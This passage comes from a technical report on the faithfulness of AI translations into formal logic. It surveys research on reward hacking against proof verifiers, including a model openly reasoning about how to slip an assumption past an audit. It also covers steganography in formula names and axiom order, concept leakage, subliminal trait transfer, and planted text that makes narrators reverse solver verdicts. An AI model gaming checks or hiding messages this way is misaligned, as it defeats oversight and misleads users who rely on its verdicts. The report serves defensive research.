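At the start of training on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny programs, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. Some of these failures were probably careless copying, because the audit counts any changed clause as a failure. The failure rate fell in every run on this benchmark, reaching almost zero for the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters. On the specifications from SWE-Proof, a collection of real software issues, the same model's failure rate ended at 0.4%.

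Honesty didn't reduce the 35-billion-parameter model's ability to write verified code. Its success rate on DafnyBench rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a simpler reward, which gave 1 for an honest complete proof and 0 for anything else, it reached only 71.0%, probably mainly because that reward gave the model nothing to learn from when every attempt failed.

The main comparisons by Ma and colleagues don't include the same training with the audit turned off. They never reward a proof that fails the audit, so the results don't show how much cheating the model would have learned if rewards had depended on the verifier alone. The high failure rates at the start and the nine cheating patterns in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* suggest that there was a real incentive to cheat.

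Ma and colleagues describe a task whose specification no program could meet. The model worked this out and used an unproved assumption to get around it, and the verifier accepted the result. The audit rejected it and applied the penalty. On the next turn, the model reasoned openly about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

This is closer to deliberate cheating than anything in Tan's five tasks, because the model had identified the proof as impossible and was looking for a way round the audit. But it is a single episode on an impossible task. Ma and colleagues penalize only what the model submits, not its reasoning. They cite earlier work in which models penalized for revealing plans to cheat learned to hide them.

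The audit's comparison with the original specification catches any change in the meaning of a clause. Its search for forbidden commands is weaker, because it misses any command that nobody thought to put on the list.

More importantly for a translator, the first half works only if there is an original to compare with. Ma and colleagues keep the specification fixed for this reason, and note that a verified program otherwise certifies "whatever the model chose to state". A developer could have experts write reference translations for the training data, but that is the same expensive remedy as labelling the digits by hand.

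### Is this misalignment or a faulty objective?

In most of these cases, the objective was at fault. Tan's model met the specifications it received. The network that swaps 0 and 1 fits its training data perfectly, and nothing in the data marks the swap as an error. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. The term doesn't imply intent here, because the digit-reading network has no information that the swap breaks a rule.

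A faulty training objective can still produce a misaligned model. Suppose a hospital buys a translator that was rewarded in training for successful proofs and learned to leave out conditions that are hard to prove. The translator will keep leaving them out even though the hospital gives it no rewards, because training changed how it translates. The system consistently does something its users don't want, so it would probably count as misaligned under Shah and colleagues' broad definition.

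A better reward can reduce this kind of bias, as the strength reward did in *Re:Form*, but it might not be enough if the model has a goal of its own. None of these experiments tested for such a goal. The impossible task is the only case here where a model's reasoning showed it trying to get round a check, and even then it seems to have been aiming for the reward.

A missing condition has the same effect on a verdict whatever caused the omission, so the hospital's patients would be no safer if the translator meant no harm. The ambulance is likewise dangerous even though its network has no goal of hitting anyone. In one respect, a learned bias is worse than random error. Some random mistakes make a proof fail, so somebody investigates. Training on successful proofs removes those mistakes and keeps the ones that help proofs succeed.

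The same process makes the bias hard to see. Training tends to remove distortions that the verifier rejects, because they earn no reward, but those it accepts can spread. If the developer then uses the same verifier to check the finished translator, it will accept most of the distortions that remain. The developer needs a check that played no part in the reward, and has to keep it out of later training too.

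It is uncertain how far this applies to the translators companies use today. The models trained on Dafny and SWE-Proof in these studies had at most 35 billion parameters, and most learned a single narrow task. A larger model may write strong specifications often enough that weak ones earn it little extra reward. But it may also be better at finding weak specifications that a verifier accepts and a reader doesn't question.

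## Can anything get past the solver, in the formula or in the final answer?

The distortions described so far change what a formal statement means, but a translator can also hide a message in how it writes the formulas without changing their meaning. After the solver has finished, a model can reverse a correct verdict when it puts the result into words. The solver's guarantee covers neither case. Ordinary programs can remove many of the opportunities to hide messages, and they can prevent reversed verdicts entirely for yes-or-no questions.

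### Differences that don't change the verdict

The names of predicates, the order of axioms and any comments have no effect on what follows from a formal statement. Here are two versions of the same one:

```
Version 1
  Employee(Anna)
  for every x: if Employee(x), then CanRequestLeave(x)

Version 2
  for every x: if StaffMember(x), then MayRequestLeave(x)
  StaffMember(Anna)
```

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. If a translator and a later reader shared a code, the translator could use the word "StaffMember" to tell the reader to treat Anna's request favourably. The solver would reach the same result whichever word the translator chose, so the message matters only if a neural model reads the formulas afterwards. Many pipelines include such a reader. Logic-LM sends failed formulas back to a model for repair, and in Huang and Deng's account of the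 pipeline, the narrator receives the formula along with the question and the verdict.

Names and order can still affect how long the solver takes. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* that small changes of this kind can make an SMT solver much slower, or stop it from solving a query it solved before. If a bank refuses every loan the solver doesn't approve in time, an unlucky order of axioms could turn an approval into a refusal. A translator could exploit this, but it would probably have to try several versions on the solver first, because the effect is hard to predict.

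### How much a short formal statement could carry

A choice among n equally available options can carry log₂(n) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a formal statement has ten axioms and eight predicates, and the translator can pick any of four synonyms for each predicate. The two choices can carry this much:

```
order of ten axioms:       log₂(10!) = log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits
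names of eight predicates: log₂(4⁸)  = log₂(65,536)    = 16 bits
```

Together they allow about 238 billion versions of the same formal statement. That is more than the number of possible eight-letter strings, about 209 billion, so the translator could encode any eight-letter word without changing the logic.

This is an upper limit because some synonyms would look odd, and axioms usually follow the order of the original text, so a reader might notice if they were shuffled. But a harmful message can be much shorter than eight letters. For example, one bit per loan file is enough to signal to a later model which applicants to favour.

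The reader also has to be able to interpret the code. Two separate models would need some way to develop a shared code, such as being trained together. Two copies of the same model might not need this, since both could have the same associations with a word.

### Writing every formula in one standard way

A canonical form removes these choices. Amrollahi and colleagues developed one to make solvers' running times more consistent, not to stop hidden messages, but the method suits both purposes. In its ideal version, a program goes through every possible order of the axioms. For each order, it replaces the names with numbered labels, starting from the first name that appears. It then keeps whichever version comes first in a fixed alphabetical order. Both versions of Anna's formal statement would end up like this:

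```
@1(@2)
for every x: if @1(x), then @3(x)
```

Amrollahi and colleagues prove that a perfect method of this kind exists for the changes they consider, which also include swapping the two sides of an "and" and writing "a < b" as "b > a". They show that running such a method is at least as hard as solving graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same shape. When they wrote, nobody knew whether a fast method for that problem existed. A computer can easily try all 3.6 million orders of ten axioms, but twenty axioms have more than two quintillion.

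For larger inputs, Amrollahi and colleagues offer a faster approximation that sorts the axioms by structure, renames everything and sorts again. It handles differences in axiom order and names but still treats "A and B" as different from "B and A", so each such pair could carry one bit of hidden information.

Even the perfect method doesn't remove other rewordings. "If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", and a translator could alternate between them. A pipeline can ban one of the two forms, but it can't ban all such variation, because no program can recognise every pair of equivalent formulas in first-order logic.

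Numbered labels also make the formulas unreadable to people. A pipeline can instead supply names from a fixed list with one approved word for each predicate. The translator then has no synonyms to choose from, and a reviewer can still understand the rules.

The translator's choices of meaning survive all of this. In the loan example, leaving out the freelance income led to a refusal however the translator read "recent" and the missed payment. The translator could therefore use those two readings to send two bits without changing the verdict. A canonical form would preserve both bits because the four combinations of readings mean different things.

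### A network that hid photographs in maps

A network can learn to hide information without anyone asking it to. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained two image networks together, one to turn aerial photographs into maps and the other to turn maps back into photographs, using about 1,000 of each. The training rewarded the networks for producing images that looked real and for recovering the original image after both conversions.

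A map shows much less than a photograph, so converting a photograph to a map and back should have lost details such as the colour of a roof. The second network recovered them anyway. In one case, it reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though the map showed only plain grey there.

Chu and colleagues traced the missing detail to variations in the map too faint for people to notice. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG compression discards fine variation that people barely see, much as a canonical form discards naming and order.

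The objective required detail that the map couldn't visibly show, so the networks learned to encode it invisibly. A developer could create a similar incentive by rewarding a translator whenever another model can reconstruct the original sentence from its formulas. Formulas lose nuances of wording, which the translator could easily store in names or comments. The experiment doesn't show that a language model would learn to do this, because the networks in it could adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, whereas a formula contains a small number of separate symbols.

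### Concepts that mean more than they should

Concept bottleneck models are closer to neural-symbolic pipelines. One network turns an image into a list of concepts that people understand, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", and a second network uses the list to predict an answer, such as the species of bird. The first network usually gives each concept a number between 0 and 1 that expresses its confidence that the concept is present. Leakage occurs when these numbers carry information beyond the concepts' intended meaning.

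Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this on images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed. They trained a network to report two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct value for both was "no" for every image, so the correct values gave no clue to whether a digit was odd or even. A second network then predicted odd or even from only the first network's numbers. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

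The numbers varied with how much each image resembled a 4 or a 5, and the second network learned to use that variation. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training did not reward it for passing information on.

Training both parts together gives the first network such an incentive. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent facts, and the right answer was "yes" whenever at least two were true. They gave the model concepts for only two of the facts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.999, while a network given the true values of the same two facts scored 0.875. The model's numbers for the two concepts had come to include information about the third fact.

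*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of the danger. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode it in the number for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the hidden information about spread, and the new recommendation could be wrong for reasons the doctor can't see.

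### Can training remove the leakage?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training requires each number to contain its concept but lets it contain other information too. They propose adding a penalty for any part of the number that the true concept can't predict.

They measured leakage by how much the numbers reduce uncertainty about useful facts missing from the concept list, beyond what the true concepts already do. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with the strongest version of the remedy.

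| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, with remedy | Right answers, ordinary | Right answers, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-arm scenes (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

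The remedy worked completely on the two simplest image sets and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. On the two simplest sets, accuracy fell sharply even though the models still identified every listed concept correctly, so the ordinary models' near-perfect scores there had depended on leaked information. The ordinary models also retained facts irrelevant to the answer. On the simple shapes, knowing their numbers removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about those facts.

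A low leakage score isn't always a good sign either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept-based model, and one scored close to zero. That model predicts its answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts wouldn't affect its answer.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers need not try to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is harmless if the model stays accurate and its answers improve when a person corrects its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to give good answers when all their concepts are correct.

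But people rarely correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained models of birds in the way Espinosa Zarlenga suggests, then corrected 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. In 91% of the orders, the predictions were at some stage worse on average than before any correction. Adding a training penalty for corrections that made predictions worse reduced the figure to 51%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Correcting only a few symbols in a leaky model can therefore make its predictions worse, even when every correction is right.

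### Why a solver is a poor accomplice

Most of these models pass on numbers with many decimal places, whereas a formula either contains the statement that Anna is an employee or doesn't. Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible when the concepts are strictly yes or no and the two networks train separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts revealed more about the images than they expected.

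The two findings are compatible. Yes-or-no values can contain extra information, but in Parisini and colleagues' setup the second network is trained on the true concepts, so it never learns to use any information that the first network's mistakes might contain. A solver is safer still because it doesn't learn at all. The risk returns when a pipeline gives the formulas to a language model, especially one trained alongside the translator, or when it passes on the translator's confidence as a number.

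*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can already hide messages in ordinary-looking text, though some are much better at it than others.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A company might also use one translator's formulas to train the next. Research on subliminal learning suggests that a trait could pass from the first translator to the second even if nobody could find it in the formulas.

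Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

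The effect can be strong. In an experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student chose cats in 91.1% of its responses, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% when it was instead trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that people and language model judges find little or no trace of the preference in this kind of training data.

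The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and a student that learns to pick the same numbers can acquire the preference too. Unlike a secret message, the preference passes to the student unintentionally. The student normally has to start as a copy of the same model as the teacher.

In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), only one of four models picked up a preference to a meaningful degree by this method, and the method failed for a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a technique called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect was usually strongest for add-ons of intermediate size.

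Even a small change of context could remove the preference. One student trained with a standard introduction that called it ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with the same introduction, but in only 1% with one that called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. However, Cloud and colleagues also found it consistently in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's own training service. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that service, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

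These experiments used lists of numbers and simple preferences rather than formulas and a tendency to mistranslate. But the numbers passed a format check, so such a check isn't enough for a company that reuses formulas as training data. Converting formulas to a canonical form should leave less room for such patterns, because it removes choices of name and order that might reflect a preference. Training the next translator from a different base model should also help.

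### A correct verdict and the opposite answer

Comments in a formula can have a more immediate effect when a narrator reads them. Huang and Deng studied misleading text planted where the narrator will see it, either inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict. The solver ignores the text and returns a correct verdict, which a checker confirms, but the narrator may then write the opposite in the answer the user reads.

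Suppose an employee, Anna, wants to know whether she is eligible for leave. The pipeline gives the solver the rules and the facts, together with the assumption that she is not eligible. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means these can't all be true, so Anna must be eligible. The narrator could report that verdict correctly but conclude that she is not eligible, which Huang and Deng call a stealthy failure. Or it could misreport the verdict and draw the same wrong conclusion, which they call a compliant failure.

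A pipeline could check for these failures with any of three comparisons. The table shows the result of each when the real verdict is "unsatisfiable".

| The narrator's answer | Reported verdict against real verdict | Conclusion against reported verdict | Conclusion against real verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfiable, so Anna is eligible." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Unsatisfiable, so Anna is not eligible." | Pass | Reject | Reject |
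| "Satisfiable, so Anna is not eligible." | Reject | Pass | Reject |

Huang and Deng prove that only the last comparison rejects every reversed conclusion and nothing else. A monitor that compares the reported verdict with the real one gets the same information from the first and second answers, so it can't reject the second without also rejecting the first. A monitor that compares the conclusion with the reported verdict doesn't have the real verdict, so it can't distinguish the third answer from an honest answer in a case where the verdict really was "satisfiable".

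Running the first two monitors together would catch both failures, but only because together they compare the conclusion with the real verdict in two steps. They would also reject an answer that misreported the verdict but still reached the right conclusion.

### Taking the model out of the answer

The reliable monitor can check the narrator's conclusion only by working out the right conclusion from the solver's verdict. A pipeline that can do this doesn't need the narrator's conclusion. If the rules and facts always settle whether Anna is eligible, a short program could print "Anna is eligible" when the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and "Anna is not eligible" when it returns "satisfiable".

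Huang and Deng prove that a perfect monitor is possible exactly when a program can compute the answer from the verdict. If the formal statement is faithful and the verdict is correct, the program never gives a reversed answer, whatever the narrator writes.

Printing the answer directly also avoids a monitoring problem. In the experiments, the narrators had to answer in two fixed lines, so a program could easily find the conclusion. Finding it in a long, friendly reply might require another language model, which could make mistakes or be misled by the same planted text.

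The guarantee covers only the part of the answer that the verdict determines. If Anna asks how to plan her leave, "unsatisfiable" doesn't settle what to tell her. A narrator could also add a misleading explanation to a correct "yes", or leave out a deadline she has to meet. Huang and Deng measured only complete reversals, and acknowledge that real attacks might aim for partial distortions.

### How often the narrators gave in

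Huang and Deng tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading systems. Without planted text, four always reported the verdict correctly, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases.

With planted text, the models reversed 61% of the conclusions. The rate ranged from 28% for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. gpt-oss-20B had never contradicted a verdict under pressure from a user, so a model that resists such pressure can still be swayed by planted text. Text that gave no instruction worked about as well as a direct order, and text inside the formula worked nearly as well as a separate note. In 57% of the reversals, the narrator still reported the solver's verdict correctly, so a monitor that checked only the reported verdict would have missed them.

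Warning the narrator not to trust the formula or the notes reduced reversals from 61% to 14%, but about half of the remaining reversals were stealthy. When Huang and Deng wrote new text designed to defeat the warning, the models reversed up to 43% of conclusions. A better prompt therefore helps but can't replace a program that prints the answer.

The study assumes an outside attacker who tricks an otherwise cooperative narrator. It doesn't test whether a narrator would reverse a verdict for its own reasons, so the 61% attack success rate doesn't measure how likely that is. Narrators can also misreport results without an attacker, as models often did in the contract experiments.

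The proofs apply more widely than the experiments, because they don't depend on why a narrator reverses a conclusion. A program that prints the answer from the verdict would prevent the reversal whether the narrator is misaligned or deceived. Removing comments from formulas would also stop a translator from planting text for the narrator in them, but it wouldn't block notes that arrive separately.

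However, both the proofs and the experiments assume that the formal statement is faithful. If one misaligned model wrote both the formula and the final answer, having a program print the solver's answer instead would stop the model from changing a "no" to a "yes", but the model could still write an unfaithful formula from which the solver would correctly derive "yes".

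## Which automatic checks catch an unfaithful translation?

Automatic checks catch most accidental mistranslations in short, simple texts. They are much less reliable at catching biased translations, because many of them compare one model's work with another's, and both models can share the same bias.

Some automatic checks compare the formal statement with the original text, some compare several translations with one another, and some only test whether a specification would accept a wrong program. Locking the specification, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues did in training, prevents later changes but does not prevent or catch a bad first translation.

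### Into English and back again

A round-trip check translates a formal statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a third translation so that a solver can make the comparison. A model turns a legal rule into a formula, puts that formula into English, and turns the English into a second formula. The solver, Z3, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Each translation is a separate call to the model with no memory of the others, and all use the same fixed vocabulary.

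One automatic check compares two formulas for the same rule. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, the two formulas matched on the first pass for 45–67% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code.

When the formulas differ, a model acting as judge compares the rule with the first formula, then the first formula with its English version, then that English with the second formula, and stops at the first mismatch. The system repairs the stage that produced the mismatch, redoes the stages after it, and repeats the process up to three times. With Claude in every role, the share of matching rules rose to 85% for traffic and 86% for wildlife.

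GPT-5.2 was much worse at locating its own faults. It attributed the fault to the first stage in 83% of rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. When prompted to consider all three stages together instead of in order, it did so for only 9% of the failed traffic rules and 16% of the failed wildlife rules, so most of its earlier diagnoses apparently came from the wording of the prompt. With Claude as the judge of GPT-5.2's translations, the share of matching rules rose from 83% to 91% for traffic and from 79% to 95% for wildlife.

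But matching formulas can both be wrong. As a separate test, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare each original rule with its English back-translation. For rules that had passed, it classed about 16% of the back-translations as unrelated to the original or contradicting it. Rules that had failed got these labels 1.4 to 2.5 times as often, so passing is some evidence of faithfulness. One member of the team also read 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts, and judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful, so most of the alarms in this small sample were false. That fits Claude's diagnoses, which put more than half of the faults in the third stage, after the formula that a pipeline would use has been produced.

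A more serious weakness is that the solver compares the two formulas only with each other, not with the original rule. Suppose the translator drops the 12-month condition from the parental-leave policy. The first formula then makes every full-time employee eligible, the English version preserves that error, and the second formula matches the first. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission repeated in this way passes the check. Dropping an awkward condition might even help a rule pass, because exceptions and nested conditions were among the most common causes of mismatches. The judge sees the original rule only after a mismatch.

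### A reader who hasn't seen the requirement

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to check a formal statement against the original requirement. The first, the informalizer, describes the formal statement in plain English without access to the requirement. The second compares this description with the requirement and judges whether they guarantee the same thing.

In one of the paper's examples, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the Dafny specification defines the result as every element except the last. The informalizer reported that the specification drops the last element, and the judge rejected the specification. A model that had just read "remove the front element" might have interpreted the code to match and missed the error.

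Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, written in Dafny and the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They made most of the unfaithful pairs by altering a correct statement, for instance by negating it. A judge could do well just by detecting edits, so about a third of the pairs contain a harmless edit, such as a double negation, and still count as faithful.

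Each score below is the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected, so guessing would score 50%. All three rows use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless edits and common faults | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
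| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Most of the improvement over the second row came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the unfaithful statements while the single model caught 95.9%, so someone who cares mainly about missed distortions might prefer the single model there. When Amster and colleagues showed the informalizer the requirement, which it normally doesn't see, the share of unfaithful statements caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

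The advantage may also disappear as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 92–96% in a single call when given both texts and the list. A two-step version that also showed the judge the formal statement scored within one percentage point of that.

A user of claimcheck has to trust both models, and the test was fairly easy for them. Each statement was short enough to take in at once. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the unfaithful statements were plain negations, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect to catch. None was written to mislead the informalizer. Because the informalizer reads formulas much as a narrator does, a misleading comment or predicate name might distort its description, just as planted text misled Huang and Deng's narrators.

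### Three translations of every question

The AWS service from the parental-leave example, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), translates in two steps, as An, Bayless and colleagues explain in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. First, language models turn a company's policy document into rules and a list of variables. The company's experts can correct this policy model, which ARc reuses for every question. Then, when a chatbot answers a customer, several language models (three in the tests) separately translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. A solver compares the translations, and by default ARc approves the answer only if all the translations agree on what it claims.

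An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 question-answer pairs, three times each, using policy models that nobody had corrected. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. ARc made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4%.

That measure favours cautious systems, since one that never approved anything would score 100%. ARc approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, so a customer who receives an approved answer has a nearly 6% chance of getting a wrong one.

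With a single translation per question, ARc approved 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, for a soundness of 98.4%. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals (63%) but also 148 of the 317 correct ones (47%), so disagreement was only a rough sign that something was wrong.

An and colleagues consider the lost approvals acceptable because a chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or hand the question to a person. On real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to get through. In another test, with up to ten rounds, two other automated judges put the soundness of the final answers at 90% and 94%, though those judges also make mistakes.

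ARc's main weakness is that it can miss errors in the policy model. All the translators use that model, so an error there can affect every answer without making the translators disagree. Sometimes a contradiction reveals the error. One airline's policy ruled out refunds for people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but listed exceptions elsewhere, including one for passengers who were denied boarding. The models had translated the rule without the exceptions. When somebody asked about being denied boarding, ARc reported that the facts contradicted the policy and identified the two conflicting rules.

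After people spent several hours correcting that policy model, wrong approvals on 62 test questions fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. About two-thirds of the questions had been used in the corrections, so the improvement on new questions might be smaller.

### A grammar instead of a second model

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) compares the model's formula with formulas derived from a hand-built grammar of English. The grammar finds the possible structures of a sentence, and fixed rules convert each one into logic. "Every student read a book", for example, has two readings: each student read some book, possibly a different one, or they all read the same book. FOL-Proof accepts the model's formula if the solver Z3 shows that it is equivalent to any of the readings. It rejects the formula only if a complete search of the readings it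 can handle finds no match, and otherwise gives no verdict.

Anyone relying on this check has to trust the grammar, the conversion rules and Z3. A language model helped write the conversion rules for each kind of text, but the check doesn't use one to reach individual verdicts.

Clark and Katz built a test of 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula. In half of the pairs, the two differed by a single change of meaning. FOL-Proof judged all 2,000 correctly, while the best language model judge got 74% right. The language models were all small, with at most about seven billion parameters, so a leading model would probably do better.

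Clark and Katz used FOL-Proof to check translations before they reached a solver, which received a question only if the translation of every sentence had passed. All of the pipeline's answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker. All three datasets use simple, regular sentences, and the conversion rules don't yet cover the kind of English found in contracts.

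FOL-Proof also accepts readings that the grammar allows but few people would intend. It accepted "No A is P" as a translation of "Some A is not P". In a leave policy, that reading would turn "Some employee is not eligible" into "No employee is eligible". A translator could exploit this by choosing whichever permitted reading produced a particular result. And because FOL-Proof works sentence by sentence, it can't check whether the formal statement needs a fact the text doesn't state, such as Harry being a person.

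### Would the specification accept a wrong program?

A tool can also test a specification without looking at the requirement. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a Dafny specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is strong, the tool has Dafny prove, from the specification alone, that two runs on the same input must give the same output. If the proof fails, the tool changes the program and looks for a version that still meets the specification but gives a different output.

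One of the programs calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The specification required only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns zero, and Dafny accepted it. Tan's model learned to give a similar answer. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. Anyone can rerun both programs to confirm the difference, so a user has to trust only Dafny and a small program that checks the evidence.

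Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 programs from two benchmarks. The tool settled 91.3% of them automatically, and the rest took extra work. Overall, 85% of the specifications were weak. One benchmark, VeriEquivBench, labels a specification strong if a language model was asked for a strong one. In its single-program files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. People assigned the labels in the other benchmark, where 19 of the 218 specifications were weak but labelled strong.

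A strong specification can still be unfaithful, though. The specification that removed the last element instead of the first allows exactly one result, so it would count as strong. A specification that excludes every difficult input could also count as strong, because the definition covers only the inputs that the specification permits. A weak specification may be faithful, for instance when the request is to return any position where a number occurs.

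*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes a specification stricter, leaves the program unchanged, and reruns the existing proof. If the proof still succeeds, the program does something that the original specification never required, and a developer has to decide whether the specification should have required it. The tool also flags outputs that a specification does not tie to the inputs. For example, if a sorting specification requires ascending order but not the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. Developers can also add small proofs about particular cases, similar to ordinary software tests.

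With these methods, Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, at least one in each. People still had to interpret what the tool flagged. Changing the specification may reveal nothing if the specification and the program are both wrong. Goldweber and colleagues describe this as rare, but the SWE-Proof results suggest it may be more common when one model writes both.

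### When two translators make the same mistake

Any check that relies on a second model assumes that this model won't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose two translators each get 10% of rules wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the rules. A comparison would miss at most that 1%, because it would still catch rules that the two get wrong in different ways. But if the second translator always gives the same output as the first, the comparison misses the full 10%.

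Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then:

share where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

A correlation of 0 means that the two translators err independently, and 1 means that they always err together. With both error rates at 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. This table applies it to 1,000 rules, pessimistically assuming that when both translators are wrong, they have made the same mistake.

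| Correlation | Both wrong | Translations disagree | Wrong among those that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.26 | 33 | 133 | 3.9% |
| 0.36 | 42 | 115 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

The two middle values come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 models. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But pairing models from different families barely reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, the share was slightly higher across families. In the formula, joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, so a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

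Other studies have found that models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

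A vote among more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

None of these studies measured translation into logic. A formula can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so honest mistranslations may coincide less often than these figures suggest. Omissions may be an exception, because a rule often has one condition that is much harder to formalize than the others.

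Running a model twice and comparing the outputs would catch some of its errors, because its outputs vary between runs, but it would miss an error the model makes every time.

### Why a shared slant survives comparison

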